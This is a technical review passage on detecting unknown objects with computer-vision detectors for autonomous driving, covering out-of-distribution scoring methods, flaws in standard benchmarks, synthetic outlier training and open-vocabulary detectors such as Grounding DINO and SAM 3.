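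Oksuz and colleagues tested detectors that had no special training for rejecting images. They averaged one minus the score over the three highest-scoring detections in each image. Using this average to separate images with trained classes from those without gave an AUROC of about 94% in everyday photographs. For Faster R-CNN, the AUROC was 99.8% on pictures of house numbers, but only 83.7% on everyday scenes with other objects. The researchers attribute the good results to the background examples in training, which can outnumber the objects a thousand to one and keep the classifier from becoming overconfident about everything new.

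Huseljic and colleagues observed much the same behaviour as Oksuz and colleagues, low scores for every trained class, but concluded that detectors can't identify unfamiliar objects. They count the low scores as a failure because an empty road produces them too, whereas Oksuz and colleagues count them as a success because a low top score leads to rejection. Oksuz and colleagues set the rejection threshold with photographs in which they had blacked out every labelled object, which supports Huseljic and colleagues' objection. An ordinary photograph of an empty road would probably be rejected along with photographs of sheep.

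The best detector for everyday photographs, a version of Deformable DETR, scored 43.5% overall. This score is the harmonic mean of three parts, so it stays low if any part is low. The detector got 88.9% for accepting and rejecting the right images, 41.7% for its boxes and confidence scores on uncorrupted images, and 29.6% for its boxes and confidence scores on corrupted images. Inaccurate detection of trained classes therefore lowered the overall score much more than wrong decisions about unfamiliar images.

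The test has no category for a familiar street with one unfamiliar patch. Its OOD images contain no trained classes, and all its other images count as acceptable, whatever else they contain. In the street photograph with crates on the road, the parked car and the two pedestrians might score 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89. Their average uncertainty is then 0.08, and the detector accepts the image regardless of the crates. Rejecting the image because of the crates would also discard three correct boxes.

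## Flagging unknown objects while the detector runs

If a detector reports crates on the road as a car, a driving system could reject that box and keep the boxes on a parked car and two pedestrians. To do so, it has to decide whether each box covers an object of a class the detector was trained on. Researchers add a function that gives every box a second score for how well its contents fit the trained classes, and the system flags boxes that score below a limit. Developers usually set this limit so that 95% of the detections on familiar images pass. FPR95 is the share of detections on unknown objects that also pass.

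The system must still decide what to do with a flagged box. If it deletes the box, the false car detection disappears, but the planning software no longer has any sign of the crates. If it relabels the box "unknown object", the vehicle can still steer around them.

### Invented outliers and sensitive layers

The detector's own confidence makes a poor flag, because unknown objects can get confident labels, as the elephants reported as cows did. The energy score uses the size of the logits instead:

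S = log Σ exp(z_i).

In the camel example, the logits for horse and cow were 3 and 1, which gives S = 3.1. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the softmax scores unchanged but lowers S to −1.9. The energy score can therefore reflect weak evidence for every class.

In 2022, Du, Wang and colleagues published VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, which trains a detector to separate known and unknown objects by a score of this kind. It needs no pictures of unknown objects, because it invents their features:

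1. For each trained class, VOS collects the feature vectors of boxes that contain the class and fits a Gaussian distribution to them.
2. It draws new vectors from the thin outer parts of these distributions. These are the virtual outliers.
3. It passes them through the detector's classification layers and trains the detector to score them as unfamiliar and real objects as familiar.

Du and colleagues also assembled the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues later examined. It counts every detection on a familiar image (from Pascal VOC or BDD100K) as a known object and every detection on an unfamiliar image (from COCO or Open Images) as an unknown one.

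SAFE (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) leaves the detector unchanged. It takes features from the backbone layers that react most strongly to unfamiliar inputs, and trains a small added network to distinguish the features of normal inputs from those of deliberately perturbed ones.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reran these methods with Faster R-CNN. Using softmax confidence as the flag gave an FPR95 of 72–81%, depending on the pair of datasets. The energy score alone gave 56–60%, VOS 37–54% and SAFE 14–51%. In 2025, two groups found serious errors in the benchmark behind these figures, so the steady progress they suggest is uncertain.

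### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar images

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, searched the benchmark's 1,852 Open Images photographs with a detector that recognises over 500 classes. It found 220 objects of trained classes, spread across 104 of the photographs. They made up 12.8% of the objects that the detector trained on Pascal VOC reported in these photographs, and 13.8% of those reported by the detector trained on BDD100K.

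Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes on the supposedly unfamiliar images, and 13 of them cover real cars. The limit accepts about 95% of known objects, so about 12 of the cars pass, as they should. If 35 of the 87 boxes on unknown objects also pass, the true FPR95 is 35/87, or 40%. The benchmark counts the 12 cars as errors too and gives 47/100, or 47%. In general,

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · F + 0.95 · c,

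where c is the share of boxes on trained classes and F is the true FPR95. With c = 13%, even a flag that caught every unknown object would have a measured FPR95 of 12%.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the errors raised FPR95 by 9.9 points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 points for BDD100K. They compared results with and without the affected images, so these figures also include the effect of any unknown objects in those images.

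The errors make it hard to compare the best methods. SAFE's lowest FPR95 was 14%, for BDD100K and Open Images. A perfect method would score about 13% there if the boxes in Lee and colleagues' run contained a similar share of trained classes, and a method could score lower only by flagging real people and cars as unknown.

The familiar images have the opposite problem, because some contain objects outside the trained classes, such as penguins and camels. Wu and colleagues estimate that this affects 16.5% of the BDD100K test images and 8.7% of the Pascal VOC ones. If a detector labels a camel "horse" and the detection is flagged as unknown, the benchmark counts a false alarm. Suppose the limit is set to reject 50 of 1,000 detections on familiar images, and 30 of the 1,000 are unlabelled camels. If the camels get the lowest scores, the limit rejects all 30 of them and only 20 of the 970 known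 objects, instead of about 48 (5%). This makes the limit too lenient, so more unknown objects pass in the unfamiliar images.

Wu and colleagues also found that the flag often scored known objects with an unusual appearance, such as birds of rare shapes or colours, as very unfamiliar, sometimes more so than most of the unknown objects. Leaving these objects out lowered the FPR95 from 54% to 45% for one of the best scores, which measures the distance to the most similar stored features. This isn't a correction in the same sense as the other two, because odd-looking birds are still known objects and an outdoor camera will come across some. The 54% is therefore closer to what a user would experience.

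### Objects that never get a box

Montoya and colleagues checked the unfamiliar images by hand and found 106 with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other trained classes. Their rebuilt test has 7,767 images, sorted into the near, far and farther groups described earlier. They also compared the flagged boxes with the labelled unknown objects, so an object that gets no box now counts against the method.

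The table gives some of their results in percent. Each unknown object is either correctly flagged, reported as a trained class, or left without a well-placed box. The last column is calculated as the remainder.

| Detector and score | Unknown objects | AUROC | Flagged | Trained class | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOS | COCO, near | 90.0 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 55 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOS | COCO, far | 89.1 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 79 |
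| Faster R-CNN, VOS | COCO, farther | 84.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 94 |
| Faster R-CNN, score on hidden layers | COCO, farther | 96.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 95 |
| RT-DETR, distance to class means | COCO, farther | 99.1 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 75 |

The detector in the fourth row has an AUROC of 96.6%, but it puts no box on 95% of the unknown objects, and AUROC excludes those objects. On the near objects, VOS had a higher AUROC than the energy score on an ordinary Faster R-CNN (90.0% against 86.5%) but flagged about the same share of the objects (24.6% against 24.8%).

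Scores also don't transfer reliably between detectors. The energy score flagged 24.8% of the near COCO objects with Faster R-CNN but none of them with RT-DETR. A developer who changes detectors therefore has to test the flag again.

### Different objects or different photographs

Besides having labelling errors, the benchmark takes its known and unknown objects from different image collections. A method for flagging unknown objects in a driving detector could therefore score well by distinguishing dashboard video from everyday photographs, whatever object is in the box. This would not help it flag an unfamiliar object on a familiar street, where all the objects appear in the same video.

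Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, built a test that takes known and unknown objects from the same collection, one not used to train the detector. They report that existing methods did much worse under these conditions. Lee and colleagues report that, in this study, the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when both kinds of object came from COCO.

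Lee and colleagues ran a similar check. They kept the benchmark's unknown objects, which come from COCO, but replaced its known objects from Pascal VOC with COCO objects of the same classes. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points, which would lower it from 79% on the benchmark to about chance. The AUROC of VOS changed by only 0.1 points, and those of the simple scores by about 2 points or less, so VOS kept its lead. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. The two studies built their tests differently, and it remains unclear how much VOS helps when known and unknown objects come from the same dataset.

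In a second check, Lee and colleagues tested the flags on boxes without any object. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size at a random position in the same image, where it overlapped no detection. A flag that depends only on the object should not distinguish between such boxes from different collections, so its AUROC should be 50%. For the driving detector, SAFE's AUROC was 43 points away from 50% on COCO and 44 on Open Images. On boxes with objects, it had been 92% and 95%, about as far from 50%. SAFE therefore separated the driving images from the others almost as well without an object in the box. VOS's AUROC was at most 13 points away from 50%.

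### Training on look-alikes

Wu and colleagues also changed the detector so that fewer unknown objects get a box in the first place. They worked as follows:

1. For each trained class, they chose similar classes that the detector doesn't cover. Cats and dogs, for instance, can share the same look-alikes.
2. They collected about 2,000 images of these classes from Caltech 256, an older image collection, and used a second detector to remove images that contained a trained class.
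3. They continued training the detector for 20 passes through its original images and the new ones together, with everything in the new images treated as background.

The total classification loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss on the look-alikes, where λ sets how strongly the detector avoids reporting them.

The table shows the number of false detections by detectors trained on BDD100K. The test consists of 1,000 images with objects similar to the trained classes (near) and 1,000 with very different objects or none (far). The added flag measures the distance to the most similar stored features.

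| Detector | Images | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | Near | 701 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10 | Far | 666 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | Near | 2,576 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN | Far | 1,634 | 242 | 167 |
| RT-DETR | Near | 3,145 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR | Far | 1,220 | 426 | 240 |

For YOLOv10, the combination removed 91% of the false detections. Fine-tuning alone removed 81% on the near images and 87% on the far ones, and lowered mAP on the trained classes by about one point.

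The benefit extends beyond the look-alikes, perhaps because the detector learns to rely less on backgrounds. The original YOLOv10 often reported birds in front of green trees, and its features were most active on the leaves. After fine-tuning, the activity was more concentrated on the objects. In some of the remaining errors, the wrong label still fit the background. For example, the detector reported a monkey on grass as a bird and a drilling platform at sea as a boat.

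A small drop in mAP can hide a larger loss of known objects. Wu and colleagues also introduced the rule mentioned earlier for Faster R-CNN, that a class has to outscore background. On BDD100K, the rule alone lowered mAP only from 26.4% to 25.2%, but recall fell from 72% to 64% while precision rose from 61% to 76%. Many of the removed boxes were on small, partly hidden or badly lit objects. Most of the removed boxes were false detections, but the drop in recall shows that some were real cars and people.

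The larger problem is that the detector doesn't report the unknown objects. Wu and colleagues found that a driving detector made over 1,000 false "pedestrian" detections on images of horses. Fine-tuning on 100 horse images cut this to about 300. For a car approaching a horse, as with the mattress in the lane, no detection may be worse than a false one. The test can't measure this problem because it treats zero detections as the ideal result.

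### Ranking a box against similar boxes

Lee and colleagues' own method, PLUM, leaves the detector and its boxes unchanged and needs no extra training. They start from two weaknesses of earlier flagging methods. First, the features of a known object vary with the size of its box and with whether the image's edge cuts the object off. Second, the last layers of a detector learn only to find and separate the trained classes, so they may discard details that distinguish unknown objects.

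With Faster R-CNN, PLUM works as follows:

1. It takes the output of the last backbone stage, which has 2,048 values at each position, resamples the part inside the box to a 7 by 7 grid and averages the 49 cells. It then scales the resulting vector z to length 1.
2. From detections on training images, it has already calculated a mean vector μ_c for each class and one matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these means.
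3. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each mean, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), and keeps the smallest. The raw score is the negative of this distance.
4. It assigns the box to one of eight groups, from four sizes and whether the box touches the image border. For a square box, the size limits are 112, 224 and 448 pixels on a side.
5. It corrects the score for any remaining effect of size within the group, then ranks it among the scores of other training detections from the same group.

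The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a box is from the class mean in each feature, relative to how much that feature usually varies. Suppose a box differs from the mean by 0.3 in each of two unrelated features. If the first usually varies by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, they add (0.3/0.1)² = 9 and (0.3/0.5)² = 0.36 to the squared distance. The first difference is therefore much stronger evidence of an unknown object.

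The final rank is

u = (1 + number of reference scores at or below the box's score) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of reference boxes in the group. PLUM flags the box if u is below a chosen level, such as 5%. In one example, Faster R-CNN reported a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Its rank was 0.002, while a real horse had a rank of 0.92.

Lee and colleagues use invented numbers to show the effect of box size. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a spread of 1, and unknown objects lie 2 farther out in both. A single limit of about 11.3 accepts 95% of known objects, but it wrongly flags 10% of the small ones and catches essentially none of the large unknown objects, whose average distance is only 2. Ranking all objects together gives an AUROC of 71%, and ranking each size separately gives 92%.

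Both changes help on real images. On Pascal VOC, the distance had an average AUROC of 58.5% when computed from the last layer before the class scores and ranked against all boxes. Using separate rankings raised it to 65.0%, using the last backbone stage raised it to 74.2%, and doing both raised it to 93.0%.

The table gives AUROC in percent for the four pairs of datasets, with Faster R-CNN.

| Method | VOC / COCO | VOC / Open Images | BDD100K / COCO | BDD100K / Open Images |
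|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.2 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Energy score | 83.6 | 82.6 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| VOS | 89.6 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| SAFE | 78.6 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| PLUM | 91.5 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 97.5 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC of the methods Lee and colleagues tested that don't use large outside models, though SAFE has a lower FPR95 in two of the four columns of results. Lee and colleagues used the standard image sets, which they describe as containing none of the classes the detector was trained on, although other researchers had already found people and tables in them. PLUM fails to flag some objects that closely resemble trained classes, including a zebra that the detector reported as a horse.

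On boxes without objects, PLUM's AUROC was within 6 points of 50% for three of the four pairs. For Pascal VOC with Open Images, the AUROC was 73.5%, so some of the 94.5% in the table probably comes from differences between the two datasets' photographs. PLUM averages only the features inside the box, but their receptive fields extend beyond it.

Separate rankings can also lower AUROC by removing a misleading advantage. With a transformer detector trained on BDD100K, PLUM scored 94.4%, compared with 95.8% for a single ranking. The single ranking benefited because about a third of the detections on unfamiliar images touched the border, compared with 2.7% on familiar ones. That difference is due more to how people framed the photographs than to the objects.

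### What the false-alarm guarantee requires

Unlike the other scores, PLUM has a mathematical guarantee that, at the 5% level, it flags at most 5% of known objects in each group, whatever the distribution of their scores. The guarantee requires the new box's score to be exchangeable with the reference scores, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. With 999 reference boxes, a new known object is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of being among the lowest 50 is 5%.

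PLUM doesn't fully meet this condition. Its reference boxes come from images the detector was trained on, and a detector may produce more typical features on those than on new images. Boxes in the same image also share its lighting and camera, so they aren't independent. Lee and colleagues therefore measured false alarms on new images from the same datasets. At the 5% level, PLUM flagged between 0.8% and 7.5% of known objects, depending on the group and dataset. With a single ranking, the range was 0% to 37%.

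These images still resemble the training data. Fog or a new city could change the features of ordinary cars and people, and the bound would no longer apply. Those cars and people might then be flagged as unknown more often, even though the detector should keep reporting them.

For BDD100K, the two groups of the largest boxes had only 68 and 97 reference boxes, too few for PLUM to flag any box in them at a level of 1%. The lowest possible rank is 1/69, or 1.4%, in the first group and 1/98, or just over 1%, in the second. This matters because large boxes often belong to the objects closest to the car. Lee and colleagues used a random sample of 10,000 training images, so a larger sample should help.

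Even a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% is high for driving. The detector reported about 21 boxes per BDD100K image, so PLUM would wrongly flag about one known object per image. Suppose 20 of 20,000 detections cover unknown objects. With a 5% false-alarm rate and the 24% FPR95 it had on COCO, PLUM would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 known objects, so only 1 or 2 flags in 100 would be right. Deleting every flagged box would therefore be far more dangerous than ignoring the flags.

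### Teaching the detector to report unknown objects

VOS, SAFE and PLUM score only the boxes that the detector reports, so they cannot flag the crates if the detector puts no box on them. Lowering the detection threshold produces more boxes to score, but also more false detections.

Human feedback has the same limit if people review only reported boxes. Caldarella and colleagues propose that cars send flagged and accepted boxes to annotators, who mark each decision as right or wrong without drawing boxes or naming classes. A small network on top of the detector then learns from their answers. They report that this reduced the share of wrongly accepted unknown objects by about 64% without changing how well the detector found the trained classes. The annotators could correct a wrong decision about a box around the crates, but they wouldn't see crates that the detector hadn't boxed.

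Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors to draw the missing boxes. Like Wu and colleagues, they used examples of objects outside the trained classes, but they labelled them as one additional class instead of background. They made the examples as follows:

1. A language model listed 90 kinds of object that would be unusual in a street, such as animals and household items.
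2. An image generator painted these objects into real street photographs, either in place of a labelled object or on empty road.
3. A second detector, which searches for named objects, drew a tight box around each painted object. It also checked whether the generator had painted the wrong thing. If it had redrawn the original car, for example, the researchers restored the photograph.

The main training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 ordinary objects and 15,604 painted ones. The table compares the resulting detector with VOS and with a detector trained only on the ordinary classes. That last detector counts as finding an unknown object if it puts any box on the object. The tests contain real objects on or near roads.

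| Test set | Training | Unknown objects found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Ordinary classes only | 142 of 557 (25%) | 144 |
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 16 of 557 (3%) | 17 |
| RoadObstacle | Painted objects | 474 of 557 (85%) | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | Ordinary classes only | 445 of 731 (61%) | 6,772 |
| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 291 of 731 (40%) | 2,359 |
| RoadAnomaly | Painted objects | 419 of 731 (57%) | 1,222 |
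| LostAndFound | Ordinary classes only | 553 of 1,928 (29%) | 3,932 |
| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 of 1,928 (17%) | 921 |
| LostAndFound | Painted objects | 1,245 of 1,928 (65%) | 2,565 |

VOS found only 16 of the 557 objects on RoadObstacle. Training on its virtual outliers changes how the detector classifies boxes, but doesn't make it propose boxes in regions it would otherwise treat as background. The detector trained on painted objects found 474, though half of its boxes were false. On the other two test sets, between two thirds and three quarters of its boxes were false. A car that braked for every box would stop constantly, so later software would have to check the boxes over several frames or against another sensor.

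The RoadObstacle images are the most similar to the training images, which also show isolated objects on the road. RoadAnomaly consists of photographs from the web, some with flocks of sheep, while the training images contained at most three painted objects each. Removing the 20 listed classes that also appear in the tests lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points for one detector and 3.6 for another. Removing 20 unrelated classes had a similar effect on the second detector, so the method doesn't depend mainly on having seen the same kinds of object.

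Training on painted objects lowered mAP on the ordinary classes from 42.2% to 40.6%. In a separate comparison by class, average precision fell by about one point for cars and pedestrians, but by 3.5 points for bicycles. Bicycles were rarer in the training images, and the generator had painted over some of them. With a quarter of the painted images, mAP fell by 0.4 points. Average precision for unknown objects on RoadObstacle was then 46.4%, compared with 48.7% with the full set of painted images and 12.0% without any.

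## Detectors that search for any named object

Open-vocabulary detectors search an image for whatever the user types. Training fixes the class list of a detector like Faster R-CNN, but the user of an open-vocabulary detector can supply a new list with every image, and can add "mattress" by typing the word instead of collecting thousands of labelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used one such detector, Grounding DINO, to draw boxes around the animals and household items they had painted into street photographs.

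### Comparing regions with names

The last layer of an ordinary detector stores one set of weights for each class. An open-vocabulary detector uses text embeddings in their place. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language network computes from a name. The detector computes a list of the same length for each candidate region, and training makes the two lists similar when the name describes the region. In simplified form,

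score = 1/(1 + exp(−v · t)),

where v is the region's list, t is the text embedding, and v · t is the sum of the products of their entries.

Suppose a mattress is lying on the road and the user asks for "car" and "pedestrian". If the products for the mattress are −2 and −4 (invented numbers), the scores are 0.12 and 0.02, and a threshold of 0.3 discards both. If the user adds "mattress" and its product is 2, the detector reports a mattress with a score of 0.88. If the user adds "sofa" instead, its product might be 1, in which case the detector reports a sofa with a score of 0.73.

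Grounding DINO also uses the text earlier in the process. Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024), in *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, describe three stages:

1. One network extracts features from the image and another from the text. Attention layers then mix the two, so the image features already depend on the prompt.
2. The detector selects the image features that best match the text as starting points for its boxes.
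3. Further attention layers compare these starting points with the image and the text again, and the detector outputs boxes and scores.

A detector that can search for both "elephant" and "mattress" does not have to label an elephant as a cow. Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann therefore asked whether the large training sets behind such detectors had already solved the problem of unknown objects. But these detectors must be given the name of what to search for, and nobody can name an unknown object in advance. The obvious workaround is a general prompt, such as "objects".

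### General prompts for unusual objects

Ilyas and colleagues tested four open-vocabulary detectors with general prompts. RoadObstacle has 447 images of objects such as stuffed toys, bottles and tree stumps on the road, some taken at night or in a snowstorm. The table gives average precision (AP) in percent, averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Prompt | Grounding DINO | OmDet-Turbo | YOLO-World | MDETR |
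|---|---|---|---|---|
| "foreground objects" | 48.3 | 19.5 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| "objects on road" | 39.8 | 28.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| "unexpected objects on road" | 15.2 | 19.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Adding the word "unexpected" to the prompt cut Grounding DINO's AP by more than half, even though the word described the objects correctly. Combining "foreground objects" and "objects on road" in a single prompt gave an AP of 21.9, while running the detector once with each prompt and merging the boxes gave 48.5. Two phrases in one prompt may interfere with each other because the text changes the image features at an early stage.

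The merged version found 457 of the 557 objects, with 350 false boxes. OmDet-Turbo found 278 with its best prompt and produced 39 false boxes. YOLOv8, an ordinary detector trained on COCO, found 412 but produced 3,994 false boxes. The researchers used a low score threshold of 0.1 to find as many objects as possible.

The best prompt also varied by location. LostAndFound shows small hazards at five locations, and Grounding DINO did best with "objects" at three of them. At the fourth, "unusual items unexpectedly found along an isolated road" raised AP from 34.0 to 46.4, with a required overlap of only 0.1. At the fifth, the anomalies were people, and the researchers used "living beings". The researchers could choose the best prompt after seeing the results, which isn't possible when a car is driving on a new road.

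RoadAnomaly has 100 photographs, mostly of large animals. The prompt included "sheep" and "animals", so it named some of the objects the detectors had to find. Even so, YOLO-World's AP was only 21.2 and Grounding DINO's was 19.5, partly because a detector often drew one box around several animals standing close together.

Prompts can also fail because the detector misinterprets them. In one image, Grounding DINO labeled ordinary cars as "unusual items". The detectors also handled negation poorly, so a prompt for everything except cars may return cars.

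In 2026, Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO on their own painted objects, adding one class for everything unknown. Compared with the merged prompts, AP rose from 48.5 to 55.6 on RoadObstacle, from 22.7 to 29.4 on RoadAnomaly, and from 22.7 to 39.2 on a filtered subset of LostAndFound. The two versions started from somewhat different training data, so the painted objects may not explain the whole gain. Even so, training on examples of unusual objects seems to work better than describing them in a phrase.

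### When the named object is absent

A detector can also draw a box around something that isn't there. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021) showed this for ordinary detectors, using 10,000 photographs of bicycles, some with parts missing. The detectors sometimes reported a missing part where it would normally be.

An open-vocabulary detector faces this problem whenever a user asks for something that may be absent. *Negative Frames Matter in Egocentric Visual Query 2D Localization* (2022) describes a related detector that searches video for an object shown in a picture. When a pair of scissors was out of view, the detector drew a box around a towel. It also made more false detections in blurry frames, which were not included in its training data.

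Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, added 3,772 photographs with no objects from COCO's 80 classes to the 5,000 in the standard COCO test, to measure how such images affect detectors. They asked the open-vocabulary detectors to find those 80 classes, so every box on the added photographs is a false positive. The table gives AP in percent. The open-vocabulary detectors in it were not trained on COCO.

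| Detector | Type | COCO | With added images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 48.5 | 44.6 | 3.9 |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 46.8 | 43.0 | 3.8 |
| GLIP | Open-vocabulary | 51.3 | 47.7 | 3.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fixed classes | 43.2 | 41.2 | 2.0 |
| DINO | Fixed classes | 58.4 | 56.3 | 2.1 |
| RT-DETR | Fixed classes | 54.3 | 48.6 | 5.7 |

The open-vocabulary detectors lost about as much average precision (AP) as typical detectors with fixed classes. This loss doesn't measure the rate of false detections per image, because a false box lowers AP only if it outscores some correct ones. The images are also harder than average, because Liu and colleagues kept only photographs on which another detector had made a false detection with a score above 0.3.

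If the prompt also names the distracting objects, a detector could correctly label a dugong, a sea mammal that detectors often label "bear". Adding the names of all 50 kinds of distracting object barely changed Grounding DINO's AP with the added images, which went from 44.6 to 44.5. Its AP on ordinary COCO images fell from 48.5 to 45.4, and only this drop made its loss shrink from 3.9 points to 0.9. Liu and colleagues warn that a known software problem may distort these results. YOLO-World gained half a point.

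### Separating presence from position in SAM 3

Judging whether an image contains a cow often requires looking at the whole scene, while placing a box requires attention to one region. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, separate the two tasks. Their model, from Meta, finds and outlines every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". It computes one presence score for the whole image and a match score for each candidate:

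score = P(phrase present in image) × P(candidate matches | phrase present).

Suppose a user asks for "cow" and the image shows only an elephant. The elephant might get a match score of 0.9, because the model learns match scores only from images that contain the named object. If the presence score is 0.1, the final score is 0.09 and the model reports nothing. If a real cow is standing next to the elephant, the presence score should be high, and only a low match score can keep the model from reporting the elephant as a cow.

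SAM 3 also trains on many phrases that describe nothing in the image. These phrases make up 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in the main training set, which has 5.2 million images. Some are hard negatives, chosen to be easily confused with something in the image.

Carion and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well the model predicts whether a named object is present. The MCC is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. If half the named objects were present, and the model had the same error rate *e* on present and absent ones, the MCC would be 1 − 2*e*. The last column assumes both conditions, so its error rates are only rough estimates.

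| Model | MCC | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short training, no hard negatives | 0.44 | 28% |
| Short training, 30 hard negatives per image | 0.68 | 16% |
| Full SAM 3 | 0.82 | 9% |
| People | 0.94 | 3% |

Hard negatives barely changed how well the model outlined objects that were present, so they helped almost entirely with recognising when an object was absent. In a separate comparison, adding the presence score raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the outlining measure from 65.4 to 63.4.

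### Checking another detector's labels

Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, use SAM 3 to flag unknown objects that another detector has reported under the wrong name:

1. An ordinary detector, here Deformable DETR, reports its boxes and class names.
2. SAM 3 searches the same image for each class name that the detector reported.
3. If SAM 3 finds an object of that class whose box overlaps the detector's box by at least 0.2, with a high enough score, the detection counts as known. Otherwise, it counts as unknown.

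If the detector labels an elephant "cow", SAM 3 searches for cows and finds none there, so the method flags the box. It needs no training for a new detector. The table compares the method with RONIN, an earlier method that redraws each object according to its label and compares the result with the original.

| Detector's training data / unknown objects | SAM3-O2D2: AUROC | SAM3-O2D2: FPR95 | RONIN: FPR95 |
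|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC / COCO | 97.5% | 6.6% | 25.4% |
| Pascal VOC / Open Images | 94.6% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| BDD100K / COCO | 98.5% | 4.6% | 26.0% |
| BDD100K / Open Images | 98.4% | 5.0% | 23.3% |

These standard test sets have known labelling errors. In one supposed failure on Open Images, SAM 3 had correctly confirmed a bottle. Görnhardt and colleagues noticed this kind of labelling error more often on Open Images than on the other sets, so the 16.5% figure is probably too high.

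A harder test used COCO photographs in which known and unknown objects can appear together. FPR95 rose to 16.2%, still below RONIN's 51.2%. SAM 3's single presence score per image may partly explain the rise, since the score can't reject an elephant when a cow is also present. With Pascal VOC and COCO, FPR95 was 3.7% for large objects and 21.7% for small ones, which are often the distant objects in a street scene.

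Most of the method's false alarms were mistakes by the detector. With Pascal VOC and COCO, the method flagged 5% of the detections on familiar images. Of that 5%, 4.73 percentage points were detector mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box on nothing, and 0.27 were real, correctly named objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm.

Class names can cause a checker to wrongly accept or reject a detection. SAM 3 accepted the label "potted plant" for a pineapple, and it rejected the label "chair" for a chair that looked more like an armchair. *DASH* (2025) reports a similar problem with OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector, which didn't count trucks or vans as cars. If a street detector's training labels include vans under "car", a checker that applies the label more narrowly will flag every van.

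The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. More seriously, it can't check an object unless the detector has drawn a box around it, a limitation it shares with VOS, SAFE and PLUM. In 37–76% of the images with unknown objects, depending on the datasets, Deformable DETR reported nothing, so SAM 3 never searched them.

### Cartoons, sketches and bad weather

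Open-vocabulary detectors are much better than classic ones at detecting familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. Carion and colleagues tested several on COCO-O, the collection of paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and bad-weather photographs. The last column gives effective robustness, calculated with the formula that Mao and colleagues fitted to classic detectors.

| Model | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
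|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 45.7 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| LLMDet | 55.6 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 | 25.2 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 30.3 |

SAM 3 lost less than one point, while the classic Faster R-CNN lost 21. The two versions of OWLv2 suggest that this robustness is easy to lose. One was partly trained on LVIS, which consists of COCO photographs with more detailed labels. That version gained 8 points on COCO but lost 18 on COCO-O. A developer who fine-tunes an open-vocabulary detector on clear-weather street images should therefore test it again on snowy images.

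Detectors that score well on COCO-O could be more likely to mistake posters for real objects. The test counts a cartoon cat as a cat, so models score higher when they detect depictions, but a car's detector should not report a photograph on a bus shelter as a pedestrian. COCO-O also doesn't include dirt on the lens, and heavy occlusion remains a weakness for at least some of these detectors, including Grounding DINO, which struggled with it in He's grocery scenes.

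SAM 3 also has trouble with specialised names, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of image such as thermal ones.

### What is outside web-scale training data

Anyone can check the training data of a Pascal VOC detector by reading the list of 20 classes and looking through the images. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the training data of open-vocabulary detectors are large, diverse and hard to analyse. They therefore defined out-of-distribution (OOD) objects as those that are rare in common street datasets such as Cityscapes and BDD100K. By that definition, a bottle on the road is OOD, but Grounding DINO was almost certainly trained on images of bottles. When it misses one, the bottle's small size, its distance or a vague prompt is a more likely cause than a lack of bottles in the training data.

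In the tests of SAM3-O2D2, an object is OOD if its class is missing from Deformable DETR's class list. SAM 3's own training data very probably included elephants, which may be why it can distinguish an elephant from a cow. The good results therefore don't show how SAM 3 would handle an object missing from its own training data.

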